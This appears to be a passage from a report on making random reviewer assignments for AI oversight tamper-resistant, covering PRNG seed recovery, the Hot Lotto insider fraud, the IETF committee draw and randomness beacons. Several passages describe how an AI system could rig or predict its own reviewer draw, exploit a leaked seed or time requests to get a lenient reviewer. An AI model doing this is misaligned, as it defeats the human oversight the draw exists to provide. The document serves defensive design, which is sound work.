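According to Owen, Claude guessed that the original software had used an ordinary generator from a 1990s programming library. It noticed that some of the curve seeds had a zero at the start of every 32-bit block, which had a 1 in 5,810 chance of happening at random. One common generator produces this pattern because its outputs are 31 bits long. Other curve seeds contained less of each output, so Claude used a standard mathematical technique to reconstruct the generator's internal state. The generator can be run backwards, so Claude could then recover the starting value, which was the time in seconds.

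Valsorda (2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*) wrote a separate program that reproduced the published values. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The seed was the 1,842nd value the original software tried.

Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so a 160-bit value from a generator started from the clock in that period has about 26 bits of possibilities, roughly the same as the number of milliseconds in a day. Valsorda allowed for any starting time in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 suitable values from each run, which gives barely 30 bits of freedom. The best-known theoretical method for planting a weak curve would have used 70 bits. The discovery therefore makes a back door much less plausible, and it doesn't weaken the curves.

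Someone recovered the method decades later, even though the NSA's engineers had forgotten it. If the same program had generated secret keys, the recovery would have compromised them. An old reviewer draw seeded from the clock would be just as exposed if a long enough record of its assignments survived. Recovering its seed could reveal confidential assignments from the same run, or future ones if the scheme still used the same method.

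The original software passed over about half of the values that seem to have met its criteria, including the 876th in the P-256 run. Valsorda suggests a bug or a checking step that used up some of the generator's output, but found no explanation that fits well. In a reviewer draw, skipped results could mean that someone had rejected unwanted names. An auditor who has the seed can look for skipped results by running the generator again and comparing its output with the log.

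### Neural networks that predict generators

An attacker who doesn't know a generator's exact rule might be able to learn it from examples. Two 2025 studies tested this with transformers, the type of neural network used in large language models.

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on many sequences from linear congruential generators, then tested them on sequences with constants the models hadn't seen. The toy generator that multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16 is a linear congruential generator, and its divisor, 16, is called the modulus.

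When the modulus stayed the same, the transformers predicted the next number perfectly for moduli up to 2^32. The number of outputs they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times larger required about twice as many. When the modulus was also new, they succeeded only up to 2^16, and the researchers counted 60% accuracy as success in that case.

The transformers exploited repeating patterns in the digits. With a seed of 7, the toy generator gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on, alternating between even and odd numbers. The last two binary digits repeat every four outputs. Larger generators of this type have the same weakness if their modulus is a power of two and they run through every possible value before repeating.

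This could make a reviewer draw partly predictable without any neural network. Suppose the software picks a reviewer by dividing each output by 20 and taking the remainder. Because 20 is divisible by 4, the reviewer's number reveals the output's last two binary digits. After seeing four consecutive assignments, an observer can narrow each later draw from 20 reviewers to five without knowing the seed, however large the generator is.

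Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, tested transformers on a harder family, permuted congruential generators, which scramble their internal state before each output. NumPy, a popular numerical software library, uses one by default. The transformers predicted versions with moduli up to 2^22. The number of outputs they needed to reach 90% accuracy was about half the square root of the modulus, or 128 for 2^16 and 1,024 for 2^22.

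The same study cut the outputs of simpler generators to a single bit. With a modulus of 2^16, a transformer still predicted the next bit with 95% accuracy after about 256 outputs. Each assignment among 20 reviewers reveals more than four bits, so showing outsiders only the reviewers' names may not protect a small, weak generator.

Transformers became harder to train as the generators grew. Once the modulus reached 2^20, transformers trained from scratch made little progress, and one was only 4% accurate after 640 outputs. Training succeeded only when it drew on smaller versions of the problem, for example by starting from a transformer already trained on one. NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state, and if the square-root pattern held at that size, a transformer would need about 9 quintillion outputs.

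That doesn't make NumPy's generator safe for assigning reviewers. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack that recovers its internal state from 64 outputs, using up to 20,000 hours of processor time, if the attacker knows the generator's constants. The attack works on full outputs, so an attacker who saw only reviewers' names would have much less information. Still, the mathematical attack did far better than pattern learning. Claude also solved the curve seeds by guessing the software and applying known mathematics, and an AI system attacking a reviewer draw would probably do the same.

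### What a secure seed needs

A cryptographic generator uses a hash function or cipher to prevent this kind of attack. Even someone who has seen all its past outputs shouldn't be able to predict the next one without finding the seed or breaking the hash function or cipher. The two 2025 studies didn't test such generators, and Tao and Barkeshli leave them to future research. Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some widely used cryptography in December 2026 but didn't name the algorithms.

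A 128-bit seed is hard to find because there are so many possible seeds to search. In principle, about 31 assignments among 20 reviewers contain enough information to identify the seed. But a million computers that each tested a trillion seeds per second would need more than 10 trillion years to try them all.

In 1999, Arkin and colleagues thought that a 64-bit seed would resist almost any search. Today, 10,000 processors, each testing a billion seeds per second, could try every 64-bit seed in about three weeks. NIST's minimum of 112 bits is a better guide, and 128 or 256 bits leave more room for error.

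Those bits must also be unpredictable. As with a PIN, hashing the time doesn't help, because an attacker can hash every likely time too. Operating systems provide secure random values that draw on hardware, and most schemes should use those. Dice would also work. Valsorda calculates that rolling 20 dice gives 51.7 bits, so 44 fair dice would give more than 112 bits. Mixing in the time does no harm as long as the seed has enough entropy without it.

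Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* describes a weak seed in jsrsasign, a JavaScript library for digital signatures. When the library runs on a server under Node.js, it fills a 256-byte starting key from the clock and 128 calls to JavaScript's ordinary random function, which isn't cryptographically secure. Its signing keys therefore depend on the state of a weak generator when the library loads.

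Each machine also needs its own seed. *Biased Nonce Sense* describes a 2012 study that compromised the keys of 1% of the servers using SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The researchers looked for servers that had reused a random number meant to be unique to each signature. They traced most of these failures to poor random number generation on small devices. Similarly, a draw server that is copied along with its generator's state, or restored from a backup, may repeat a sequence of assignments that outsiders have already seen.

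### When the seed leaks

Anyone who obtains a leaked seed can compute future assignments without any search, however good the generator is. Someone who writes the generator may not need to steal the seed, as the Hot Lotto fraud in the United States showed.

A seed can leak through an error log, a backup, a copy of the server's memory or a value left in the source code. An AI system that helps maintain the server might come across it during ordinary work. The assignments would still look random, so records of who opened the file might be the only evidence of the leak.

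Regular reseeding limits the damage from a stolen seed. If the scheme takes a completely new seed from a hardware generator every 100 draws, one stolen seed exposes at most 100 assignments. But the new seed needs full entropy. If the software mixes only 10 fresh bits into the old seed, the thief can try all 1,024 possibilities and use the next three or four assignments to find the right one.

Operators who publish a seed so that outsiders can check a draw should do so only after completing every draw that depends on it, and then switch to a new, unrelated seed. Drawing each number directly from a hardware generator, as Poland's SLPS does, leaves no seed to steal. But outsiders then can't recompute the number, so they need other evidence that nobody replaced it.

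## The Hot Lotto fraud: an insider who wrote the generator

Eddie Tipton wrote the program that several American lotteries used to draw their winning numbers, so he didn't need to steal a seed. He worked from 2003 to 2015 for the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplies number-picking computers to lotteries in more than 30 states, and was its information security director for the last two years. In 2017 he admitted installing code that made the numbers predictable on certain days. He passed the numbers to his brother Tommy, his friend Robert Rhodes and others, and often split the winnings with them, according to the Associated Press article *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam*.

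By inference, an AI system that wrote the draw software for its own reviewers would be in Tipton's position.

### What the code did

The most detailed account is in the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016). Wisconsin received three draw computers from the association in 2004 and used them for games such as Megabucks, in which players choose six numbers from 1 to 49. One file in the draw program could redirect it to a different routine when three conditions held:

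- It was day 147, 327 or 363 of the year, which outside leap years means 27 May, 23 November or 29 December.
- It was a Wednesday or a Saturday, when Megabucks held its draws.
- It was after 8 p.m.

The routine then computed two seeds from facts such as the computer's name, the range of numbers in the game and how many numbers it had to draw. An algorithm turned the seeds into winning numbers, so someone who knew the algorithm and all these facts could calculate the winning numbers days before the draw. The results looked like those of any other draw. On 29 December 2007, for example, they were 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49.

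The code rarely altered a draw. The three dates always fall on three neighbouring days of the week, so at most one of them can be a Wednesday or a Saturday in any year. Megabucks held about 104 draws a year, and investigators identified four altered ones, one in each year from 2007 to 2010.

Tipton couldn't narrow the result to a single set of numbers because the seeds depended on which computer made the draw, and Wisconsin kept two in use and one in reserve. Rhodes told investigators that Tipton gave him index cards with many sets of numbers and told him to play them all, perhaps for this reason. Megabucks has almost 14 million possible results, or 23.7 bits of entropy. A list of 100 candidates would reduce that to 6.6 bits.

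Rhodes won a $2 million jackpot this way in 2007. Before the draw of 29 December 2010 he had second thoughts and played only some of the sets. He later found the winning numbers among those he had skipped.

### The prizes

CNNMoney's *Ex-lottery worker who rigged winnings gets 25 years in prison* (2017) describes a scheme involving seven tickets in five states. Tipton himself bought two of them in Kansas, according to a news report quoted by Gelman (2016). Rob Sand, who prosecuted the case in Iowa, said in an interview for A&E's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022) that the tickets had a face value of more than $20 million, but the lotteries paid only $2 million to $3 million.

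| Draw | State and game | Prize | Tipton agreed to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | Colorado Lotto | Included $568,990 won by Tommy Tipton | $1.1 million |
| December 2007 | Wisconsin Megabucks | $2 million jackpot, or $783,258 in cash after tax | $391,000 |
| December 2010 | Kansas 2by2 | Two tickets worth $44,000 | $30,000 |
| December 2010 | Iowa Hot Lotto | $16.5 million jackpot, never paid | Nothing |
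| November 2011 | Oklahoma Hot Lotto | Jackpot | $644,000 |

The Wisconsin repayment is half of what the state paid out, which fits Rhodes's statement that he and Tipton had agreed to split the money equally.

### Why certification missed it

The World Lottery Association acknowledges in *Random chance is the essence of the lottery* that electronic draws usually take place behind closed doors. Players usually can't watch them as they can watch numbered balls drop out of a machine, so they depend on someone having checked the software.

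The association normally submitted the code for new machines to outside examiners before a lottery used it. But the altered file on the Wisconsin computers wasn't the one the association had submitted, so the examiners could have read every line they received without finding anything wrong.

Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had described to him how he made the switch. By this account, Tipton compiled the program, turning the source code into a file the computer could run, on camera while an outside auditor watched online, but still inserted his own file, which had the same size and checksum as the genuine one. This is second-hand testimony from a co-defendant, but it is technically plausible. A checksum is a short value used to detect accidental changes to a file. For one common 32-bit type, a programmer who can freely choose four bytes of the file can produce any checksum. Doing the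 same with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is infeasible. Alternatively, the auditor may have taken the reference checksum from the altered file.

Rhodes also said that the altered code would spread whenever someone copied the software to another machine. One substitution could therefore have compromised lotteries in several states.

Testing the output wouldn't have helped much either. For example, AGCO's *Random Number Generator (RNG)*, a standard from the gambling regulator in Ontario, Canada, requires the numbers to pass tests of how often each one appears and whether successive numbers are related. Tipton's program behaved normally on ordinary days, so it would presumably have passed then. In the records of past draws, one altered draw a year would be as hard to spot as one steered case among thousands.

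A more suspicious tester could have set the computer's clock to a future date and run the same draw twice. A fair Megabucks draw has a 1 in 14 million chance of repeating its result, but on a trigger date the altered program would probably have repeated it every time. Checking every evening in the next ten years, at two draws each, would take about 7,300 draws, which a computer could do quickly. But this test works only because the trigger was a date. In a reviewer draw, the trigger might be an unusual phrase in a request, and no tester could try every phrase.

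### Why the other safeguards failed

In Iowa, the Hot Lotto computers stood in a draw room with a security camera and had no internet connection. Officials flipped a coin before each draw to decide which of two computers to use. These measures did little to restrain someone with a legitimate reason to be in the room, according to the Iowa Supreme Court's 2017 opinion, FindLaw's *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*.

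On 20 November 2010 Tipton entered the draw room to adjust the computers' clocks. The camera was malfunctioning and recorded only about one second of every minute. Colleagues in the room noticed nothing unusual, but they relied on his expertise. At his trial in 2015, prosecutors suggested that he had used a thumb drive during the visit to install a rootkit, a program that changes how a computer works while hiding from checks.

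Later evidence from Wisconsin points to a simpler method. If the Iowa computers already contained the altered file, Tipton only needed to adjust the clocks, and a working camera would have shown him doing it.

The coin flip added only one bit of randomness that Tipton couldn't control, so he could get round it by playing the numbers for both computers. The buyer of the winning ticket had bought two tickets, which Iowa's court of appeals took as a sign that the buyer knew about the two computers. Each extra flip would have doubled the number of combinations Tipton had to play, so with twenty flips mixed into the seed he would have had to play about a million.

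Separation of duties protected the prize money better than it protected the draw. In April 2015 the Iowa Lottery's chief executive, Terry Rich, told legislators that the jackpot had stayed safe because no one person held all the keys needed to collect it (Lynch 2015, *Iowa Lottery chief*). That was true of the Iowa jackpot, but four other states had paid out. Two years after speaking to the legislators, Rich said that Tipton had had "the keys to the kingdom". Tipton had written the program, serviced the computers and worked in the association's security team. In Wisconsin, he sometimes had remote access to the computers and helped update their software shortly before Rhodes's win.

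After Tipton's arrest, the association commissioned an outside audit, which found that the association lacked security protocols and oversight. The Iowa Lottery's head of security then recommended suspending four games, according to Fox Business' *Memo*. Rich kept them on sale, partly because the auditor had seen no evidence that anyone was exploiting the weaknesses. This offered limited reassurance, because a rigged draw looks normal. But the lottery had already removed the machines Tipton built, and it eventually stopped using any of the association's generators.

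### How the fraud came to light

The draw's own safeguards never raised an alarm. Tipton's difficulty was that someone had to claim the money.

A man bought the winning Hot Lotto ticket at a convenience store in Des Moines, Iowa, on 23 December 2010. Nobody tried to claim the prize until the following November, when a Canadian named Philip Johnston telephoned the lottery and gave the ticket's security number. He said he had worn a suit when he bought it, but the store's video showed otherwise. On 29 December 2011, little more than an hour before the deadline, lawyers presented the ticket on behalf of a trust in Belize. They wouldn't identify the buyer, so the lottery refused to pay, and the lawyers withdrew the claim in January.

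Investigators withheld the video to help them weed out false claims. When they released it in October 2014, an employee of the Maine lottery recognised Tipton's voice. A jury convicted Tipton in July 2015, although the prosecution could not show jurors an altered program because the lottery's computers from 2010 had been routinely wiped.

After the conviction, a tipster suggested looking again at Tommy Tipton's win in Colorado. The FBI had come across that win years earlier, when Tommy tried to exchange banknotes with consecutive serial numbers at a fireworks dealer, but had closed the case. Rhodes was the link between the Wisconsin jackpot and the attempt to cash the Iowa ticket. Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016) reports that six prizes linked to Tipton all came from draws on 23 November or 29 December. A lottery that checked only its own winners would have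 had little chance of seeing this pattern.

Investigators then found the evidence missing from the Iowa trial on Wisconsin's three computers, which the state had retired in 2013 and locked away without wiping. Analysts recreated the conditions of the four suspect draws on those machines and got the same winning numbers each time.

In June 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court overturned Tipton's first conviction. Radio Iowa reported that the court dismissed the tampering charge because prosecutors had brought it too late, and ordered a new trial on the other charge because of a faulty jury instruction. By then Tipton had agreed to plead guilty to the wider scheme. In August a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison, though Sand expected him to serve no more than five. Tipton later sued the state, claiming that it had pressured him into pleading guilty to crimes he hadn't committed. The repeated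 draws show that the Wisconsin computers contained rigged code, whether or not that claim is true.

Unlike a lottery cheat, someone who rigs a reviewer draw doesn't have to present a winning ticket. The AI action goes ahead once the chosen reviewer approves it, and nobody has to explain how the submitter got that reviewer. An AI oversight scheme therefore can't rely on the kind of mistake that exposed Tipton and needs to check the software directly for alterations.

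### Reviewing the source and reproducing the build

A careful reviewer who saw the altered source code would probably have asked why a lottery program needed to recognise three particular days. Subtler flaws can survive review. CCC's *How do we know our PRNGs work properly?* reports that a weakness in the random number generator of the encryption program GnuPG lasted 18 years despite several expert audits. Reviewers can also be dishonest. *Backdooring the Lottery and Other Security Tales in Gaming* (Fritschie and Teitelman, 2017), by two analysts from the firm that audited the association, discusses Tipton alongside Ron Harris, who checked casino software for Nevada's gambling regulator and used his access to rig games.

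The main weakness in Tipton's case was the gap between the code that examiners saw and the file on the machines, which reproducible builds could have closed. Compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, because the tools insert details such as the time or folder names. An inspector who finds a difference can't easily tell whether it matters. Developers make a build reproducible by removing this variation, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file.

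A lottery or an AI oversight scheme could use this as follows:

1. An independent laboratory reviews the source code and compiles it on its own computer.
2. A second organisation compiles the same code and confirms that it gets the same file.
3. They publish the file's SHA-256 hash.
4. Before the draw, someone other than the author hashes the file on the draw computer and compares the result.

The last step would have caught the altered Wisconsin file before it affected any draw. The same procedure would help show that Poland's justice ministry runs the code it says it runs, if the ministry let outsiders inspect both the code and the computer.

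The inspector should read the disk from a separate, trusted computer. At Tipton's trial, a network engineer from the association testified that its hash check wouldn't detect a rootkit. The comparison also has to cover everything else that can influence the draw, including the operating system, and someone has to repeat it after every update. The comparison offers no protection if the laboratory approves source code that already contains the trick.

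### Outside randomness and replay

Tipton had to know the likely numbers before he bought a ticket. He could not have predicted them if the program's seed had included randomness that someone else generated after ticket sales closed, for example by rolling dice in public. Lecture notes from UC San Diego recommend combining several sources of randomness in case an attacker controls some of them. But an altered program could ignore the dice, so someone else has to recompute the result.

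That requires a copy of the exact software and a record of every input, including the seed. Public Gaming's *Szrek's Trusted Draw Solution and Electronic Draw System Attested for Nonrepudiation* describes a commercial product in which a separate audit system checks the seed and recreates the draw. The claim that the product provides "conclusive proof" of integrity comes from promotional material. Many other systems never store their random values because the values are too secret (Beery, 2024), so investigators have nothing to analyse.

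A successful replay shows only that the program turned the recorded seed into the recorded result. If Wisconsin had logged Tipton's two seeds and replayed the draw from them, the numbers would have matched. The auditor also needs evidence of where the seed came from, and should run the replay on a copy of the program built from the reviewed source code.

Wisconsin could recreate its draws because it had kept the old machines, but routine housekeeping had made this impossible in Iowa. An AI oversight scheme could archive each version of its draw software and the inputs to every draw for as long as anyone might question a decision.

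## Public randomness: the IETF's committee draw and randomness beacons

Tipton could list the likely winning numbers because his program used only facts he knew in advance. A draw that depends on a future public event removes this advantage and lets anyone repeat the calculation afterwards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has picked a committee this way for more than 20 years. Randomness beacons are a faster source, publishing signed and timestamped random values at regular intervals.

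### How the IETF draws its committee

Every year the IETF draws ten volunteers to be the voting members of its nominating committee, which nominates people for leadership posts. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, set out the method, partly to protect the official who runs the draw from suspicion. It works like this:

1. The committee's chair, who doesn't vote on nominees, publishes a numbered list of eligible volunteers.
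2. The chair also publishes the formula and names the future data it will use, such as the results of particular lotteries on particular dates.
3. When the results come out, the chair writes them as one line of text. Each source's numbers run from smallest to largest, with a full stop after each number and a slash after each source.
4. A program adds a counter to both ends of the line and hashes it, which gives a very large number. It divides this by the number of volunteers. The remainder plus one is the list position of the first person selected.
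5. That person leaves the list, the counter goes up by one, and the program hashes the line again to pick from the remaining names.

Sorting the numbers prevents disputes, because some reports give lottery results in the order drawn and others in numerical order.

The formula uses MD5, an old hash function for which researchers can construct two inputs with the same output. This doesn't help an attacker who can't choose the lottery results.

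Under the IETF's current rules, a selection method is fair if every eligible volunteer is equally likely to be selected, and unbiased if nobody can steer the outcome. The method must use random data that nobody can know before the day of the draw.

In 2003 the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority also used Eastlake's method to choose "xn--", the prefix that marks domain names containing non-English characters. Choosing it randomly made it harder to register names with the prefix in advance.

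### A draw with 25 names

Eastlake gives an example with 25 volunteers and three invented sources: a lottery number, the winning horses at a racecourse and six numbers from another lottery. The results make this line:

9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./

The program divides the first hash by 25, which leaves a remainder of 16, so it selects number 17 on the list, Lee. It then divides the second hash by 24, which leaves 6, so it selects number 7, Doc. A scheme that needed only one reviewer could stop after the first selection.

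If an official changes the list after seeing the lottery results, the first hash stays the same, but the program divides it by a different number.

| Late change | Position selected | First person selected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 25 | Lee |
| Remove one of the first 18 names | 18 of 24 | Chastity, formerly 19 |
| Remove one of the last seven names | 18 of 24 | Longsuffering |
| Add a name at the end | 22 of 26 | Sloth |
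| Add a name at the top | 22 of 26 | Pride, formerly 21 |
| Add a name at position 22 | 22 of 26 | The new person |

An official who may still add one name to the list can therefore put a friend in the position that will be selected. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the altered list will get the same result.

To prevent this, Eastlake recommends never changing the numbering after publication. If someone's eligibility is in doubt, the name stays on the list, and the chair skips it if it is drawn and the person proves ineligible. The mistake then affects one seat instead of the whole result. People who complain after the deadline that their names are missing should be turned down automatically.

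### Choosing the sources

The sources need enough entropy for the number of possible results. For N people drawn from a pool of P, the required number of bits is:

log₂ [P! / (N! × (P − N)!)]

There are about 3.27 million ways to choose ten people from 25, so choosing at random takes 22 bits of randomness. A four-digit lottery has only 10,000 results, or about 13 bits, so on its own it could produce at most 0.3% of the possible committees. Picking one reviewer from 20 takes 4.3 bits.

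Eastlake prefers lotteries to share prices and trading volumes, which can become ambiguous when companies merge, trading stops or a newspaper rounds its figures differently. Three or four sources are enough, and ten are too many, because each extra source makes it more likely that one will be delayed or cancelled, which may force the chair to make a judgement. If each source had a 99% chance of arriving as planned, all four would do so 96% of the time, and all ten 90% of the time.

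The last source to produce its result should have plenty of entropy. If the earlier sources supplied nearly all the randomness, someone with a little influence over the last one could calculate how each possible value would change the draw and push for the value they preferred.

Eastlake thought that anyone who rigged a lottery would almost certainly do it for the money. The Hot Lotto fraud fits that view, but Tipton could also have narrowed down the possible results of any committee draw that relied only on a game he had rigged. Using several lotteries run by different organisations gives better protection.

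### The 2006 rerun

In 2006 the chair, Andrew Lange, chose the number of shares traded in 12 companies as the source of randomness, according to the IETF's call for volunteers (2006). Eastlake had recommended using fewer sources and had advised against this kind, but the dispute that followed was about the list of volunteers.

Lange published the list late because several volunteers' eligibility was in question. The list also included a member of the Internet Architecture Board, whose members can't serve on the committee. The draw didn't select that person, but on 30 August, after consulting members of the leadership bodies, Lange announced a second draw. It would use the same list without the board member, and the same companies' trading figures for 31 August. Farber (2006) reproduced the announcement in *more on Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here*.

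The decision caused an argument on the IETF's mailing list (2006). Michael StJohns saw no reason for a new draw, since the chair could have skipped an ineligible person and taken the next name. Brian Carpenter, who then chaired the IETF, believed starting again was the only way to be sure the selection was unbiased. John Klensin replied to Carpenter (2006) that a second draw would be unbiased if the decision to hold it came before anyone knew the first result. Another participant objected (2006) that the process works only if the official has no freedom of choice.

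Klensin's argument is stronger. Nothing suggests that Lange wanted a different committee, but someone else with the power to order a new draw after seeing the result could use it to reject a committee they disliked. A participant who noticed an error early could also wait and report it only if the draw went badly. The rules of an AI oversight scheme can prevent this by specifying in advance which errors cancel a draw and which only disqualify the person affected.

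Later chairs have paid more attention to the order of events. In 2025 people complained that some of the lottery draws would be held too early. IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) explains that the chair changed the dates so that all the results would come after 7 July, the deadline for contesting the list. The list of 192 volunteers appeared in the order the formula would use. IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) says the draw would need new sources if the chair accepted a complaint about a missing name after the first results were out. Eastlake's rule of rejecting late complaints is harsher on the missing volunteer, but it prevents anyone from using a late complaint to force a new draw.

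### When someone declines a seat

In 2015 one of the ten people selected couldn't serve. The chair announced a "re-run" with the same formula and lottery results, which would produce an 11th name (IETF's *Nomcom 2015* (2015)). Unlike the 2006 rerun, this couldn't change the other nine members, and anyone could already have worked out the next name.

That predictability also means that someone who declines a seat in effect hands it to a known person, as Eastlake (2024) points out in a draft revision of *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*. Some people in the IETF consider this a problem and others don't. The draft, which expired in December 2024, offered an optional fix in which the chair prepares secret random values before the draw and uses them to reshuffle the remaining names after each refusal.

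The weakness could matter more when there is only one reviewer. If everyone can see that a lenient reviewer is next in line, an attacker only needs to persuade or pressure the current reviewer to step aside. Choosing the replacement with fresh randomness would hide the next name, but each refusal would then trigger a new random draw.

### The 2026 draw

The IETF's latest draw used four lotteries, in the United States, Europe, New Zealand and Western Australia. The American lottery, Powerball, is run by Tipton's former employer, the Multi-State Lottery Association, but it draws numbered balls. IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) gives the winning numbers, the line of text and every hash. Dividing the first hash by 168, the number of volunteers, leaves a remainder of 20, so volunteer number 21 was selected first.

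New Zealand's numbers came last, on 11 July. There were seven, each from 1 to 40, and since the formula sorts them, there were about 18.6 million possible results, or 24 bits. Even someone who knew the other three results on 10 July would have had little idea who would be selected.

The draw needed 13 names to fill ten seats, because no more than two members may have the same employer. The chair skipped three people from Huawei because two of its employees had already been selected. Huawei staff had listed differently named companies in the group as their employers, so the chair had to decide whether these counted as one employer. The chair's reading of the rule seems sensible, but a list of which companies count as one employer, published before the draw, would have made that decision unnecessary.

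The chair was less careful with the timetable. He or she announced the updated sources on 8 July, the day of the Powerball draw and three days before the last lottery result, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026). The rules recommend announcing the list and method at least a week before the draw. They also give people at least a week to challenge the result, but the chair declared the challenge period over on 15 July, four days after the last lottery result, in a message that also gave 22 July as the end of a challenge period. None of this suggests that anyone manipulated the selection, and anyone can still repeat the calculation.

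### The NIST beacon

Lotteries are too slow for an AI system that needs approval within minutes, but NIST's beacon publishes a value, called a pulse, every 60 seconds. Each pulse contains 512 random bits, a sequence number, a timestamp, a hash of the previous pulse and a digital signature that shows it came from the beacon. If the operator altered an old pulse, its hash would no longer match the one in the next pulse, so anyone with a copy of the chain could detect the change.

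The beacon produced more than two million pulses between 2013 and 2018, so checking every link would be slow. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes shortcuts that connect any two pulses up to 50 years apart through fewer than 200 others.

The chain protects old values better than new ones. Each pulse includes a commitment to the random value that the next pulse will reveal, so the beacon's computers must already hold that value at least a minute before publication. An insider or intruder who could read it would have time to work out the next reviewer and tell an accomplice. An AI system with this information could time its request to get a lenient reviewer.

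A malicious operator might also bias the output. The beacon's final output is a hash of the rest of the pulse, including the commitment to the next value. The operator could try different next values until the output selected the reviewer they wanted. With 20 equally likely reviewers, this would take 20 attempts on average, and the beacon's signature would be valid for whichever output the operator published. The intrusions Kelsey and colleagues consider include predicting outputs, biasing them and rewriting the beacon's history.

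The beacon's design limits some of these attacks. It combines the output of at least two random number generators, so a fault in one shouldn't make the result predictable. One of them is a quantum generator that NIST built (2020). The operator can also insert outside data that nobody could have known earlier, which shows that later pulses weren't calculated years ahead. But outsiders can't confirm that the operator used the generators honestly or kept the next value secret.

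The operator could also withhold a pulse. The gap would be visible, but a scheme that used the next pulse instead would give the operator a second chance to get a preferred reviewer.

NIST launched a prototype randomness beacon in 2013 and upgraded it in 2018. It still labels the service a beta version and "work in progress". The technical reference is also still a draft, which NIST was still developing in January 2025. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* proposes using beacons to assign court cases to judges and to choose which government officials to audit. A court or auditor that did so would still have to protect the list of names. The University of Chile has also run a public beacon.

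### drand: several operators and one signature

A randomness beacon run by one operator has a single point of failure. Verdict cited the Hot Lotto fraud when it reported the launch of a decentralised beacon that combines several sources. The League of Entropy, a group of organisations, runs drand, a network in which several operators must cooperate to produce each value. Its original network was designed to publish a value every 30 seconds, and a newer one, quicknet, every three seconds.

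The network uses a threshold signature. In an ordinary digital signature, one person signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A threshold signature divides the private key into shares, and a minimum number of shareholders must take part in signing. On quicknet, the message is based on the round number, and the random value is a hash of the signature.

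A toy version with three operators, any two of whom can sign, shows how this works. Let the private key be 7, and pick a line that passes through 7 when x is 0, such as:

y = 7 + 3x

The operators' shares are the values of y at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. One point isn't enough to work out the line, but two are. Suppose this round's message corresponds to the number 4, so the full signature is 7 × 4 = 28. Each operator multiplies their share by 4 and publishes the answer: 40, 52 or 64. Any two answers give the signature:

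- Operators 1 and 2: 2 × 40 − 52 = 28
- Operators 1 and 3: (3 × 40 − 64) / 2 = 28
- Operators 2 and 3: 3 × 52 − 2 × 64 = 28

In this example, an observer could find the key by dividing 28 by 4. The real scheme replaces the multiplication with an elliptic-curve operation that is easy to perform but extremely hard to reverse. The operators also create their shares together, so the whole key never has to exist in one place. A higher threshold replaces the line with a curve that takes more points to determine.

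Each round has only one valid signature, whichever operators take part, so once the key is fixed, they can't try several values and publish the one they like. They can still collude to learn values early or refuse to sign, and the threshold determines how many operators each attack requires. The table uses an imaginary network of 20 operators.

| Signatures required | Operators who can predict values by colluding | Operators who can stop the network by refusing |
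|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 |

A group of operators large enough to sign could calculate the values for any number of future rounds, as long as the network kept the same key. This would leave no trace in the published values. The operators therefore need to be independent in practice. Eleven organisations that run the same vulnerable software on the same cloud service might offer little more protection than one.

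Refusing to sign is less useful to an attacker. When the operators resume, the missing round will have the same value it would have had before, so refusing can't produce a different draw if the scheme waits for that round. However, the AI action has to wait too.

In mid-2026, the League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed all systems working and 100% uptime over the previous 90 days. This is good evidence of reliability, though it can't show whether operators have colluded.

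### CURBy: quantum measurements with a record

The Colorado University Randomness Beacon, or CURBy, generates random numbers from measurements of entangled photons. NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder presented it in 2025 as a public service that provides a daily stream of them, according to Help Net Security's *CURBy*.

CURBy relies on a Bell test, which works like a game. Two devices, too far apart to communicate before answering, each receive a random question, 0 or 1, and answer 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, when the answers must differ. Devices that fix their answers in advance can win for at most three of the four possible pairs of questions, or 75% of the time. Devices that use entangled particles can win about 85% of the time. If two devices win clearly more than 75% of the time over many rounds, at least some of their answers can't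 have been fixed beforehand.

A Bell test is stronger evidence of unpredictability than a statistical test of the output, because a good pseudorandom generator would pass the statistical test even if someone had stolen its seed. But NIST notes that Bell tests reassure the people who run the experiment. Anyone else still has to trust that they reported the real measurements.

The record is meant to help with this. According to The Quantum Insider's *NIST-led Team Uses Quantum Mechanics to Make a Factory For Random Numbers*, CURBy turns the measurements into 512 random bits, and a system called Twine attaches a hash to each set of data. Several organisations can take part in generating and certifying the result. According to Quantum Computing Report, users can check the published logs, and the design allows for links with other beacons later.

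Nobody can know the result before the measurement, but people in the laboratory might see the data before the public does. They might also discard an unwelcome run and repeat it, or publish nothing. If the system records a hash of each run's data before anyone can calculate the final bits, a discarded run should leave a visible gap. The protection depends on how the organisations divide the work as well as on the physics.

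A value published only once a day comes too slowly for most AI approvals. Using it to seed a whole day's draws would be worse, since anyone could then calculate every assignment that day.

### Combining sources

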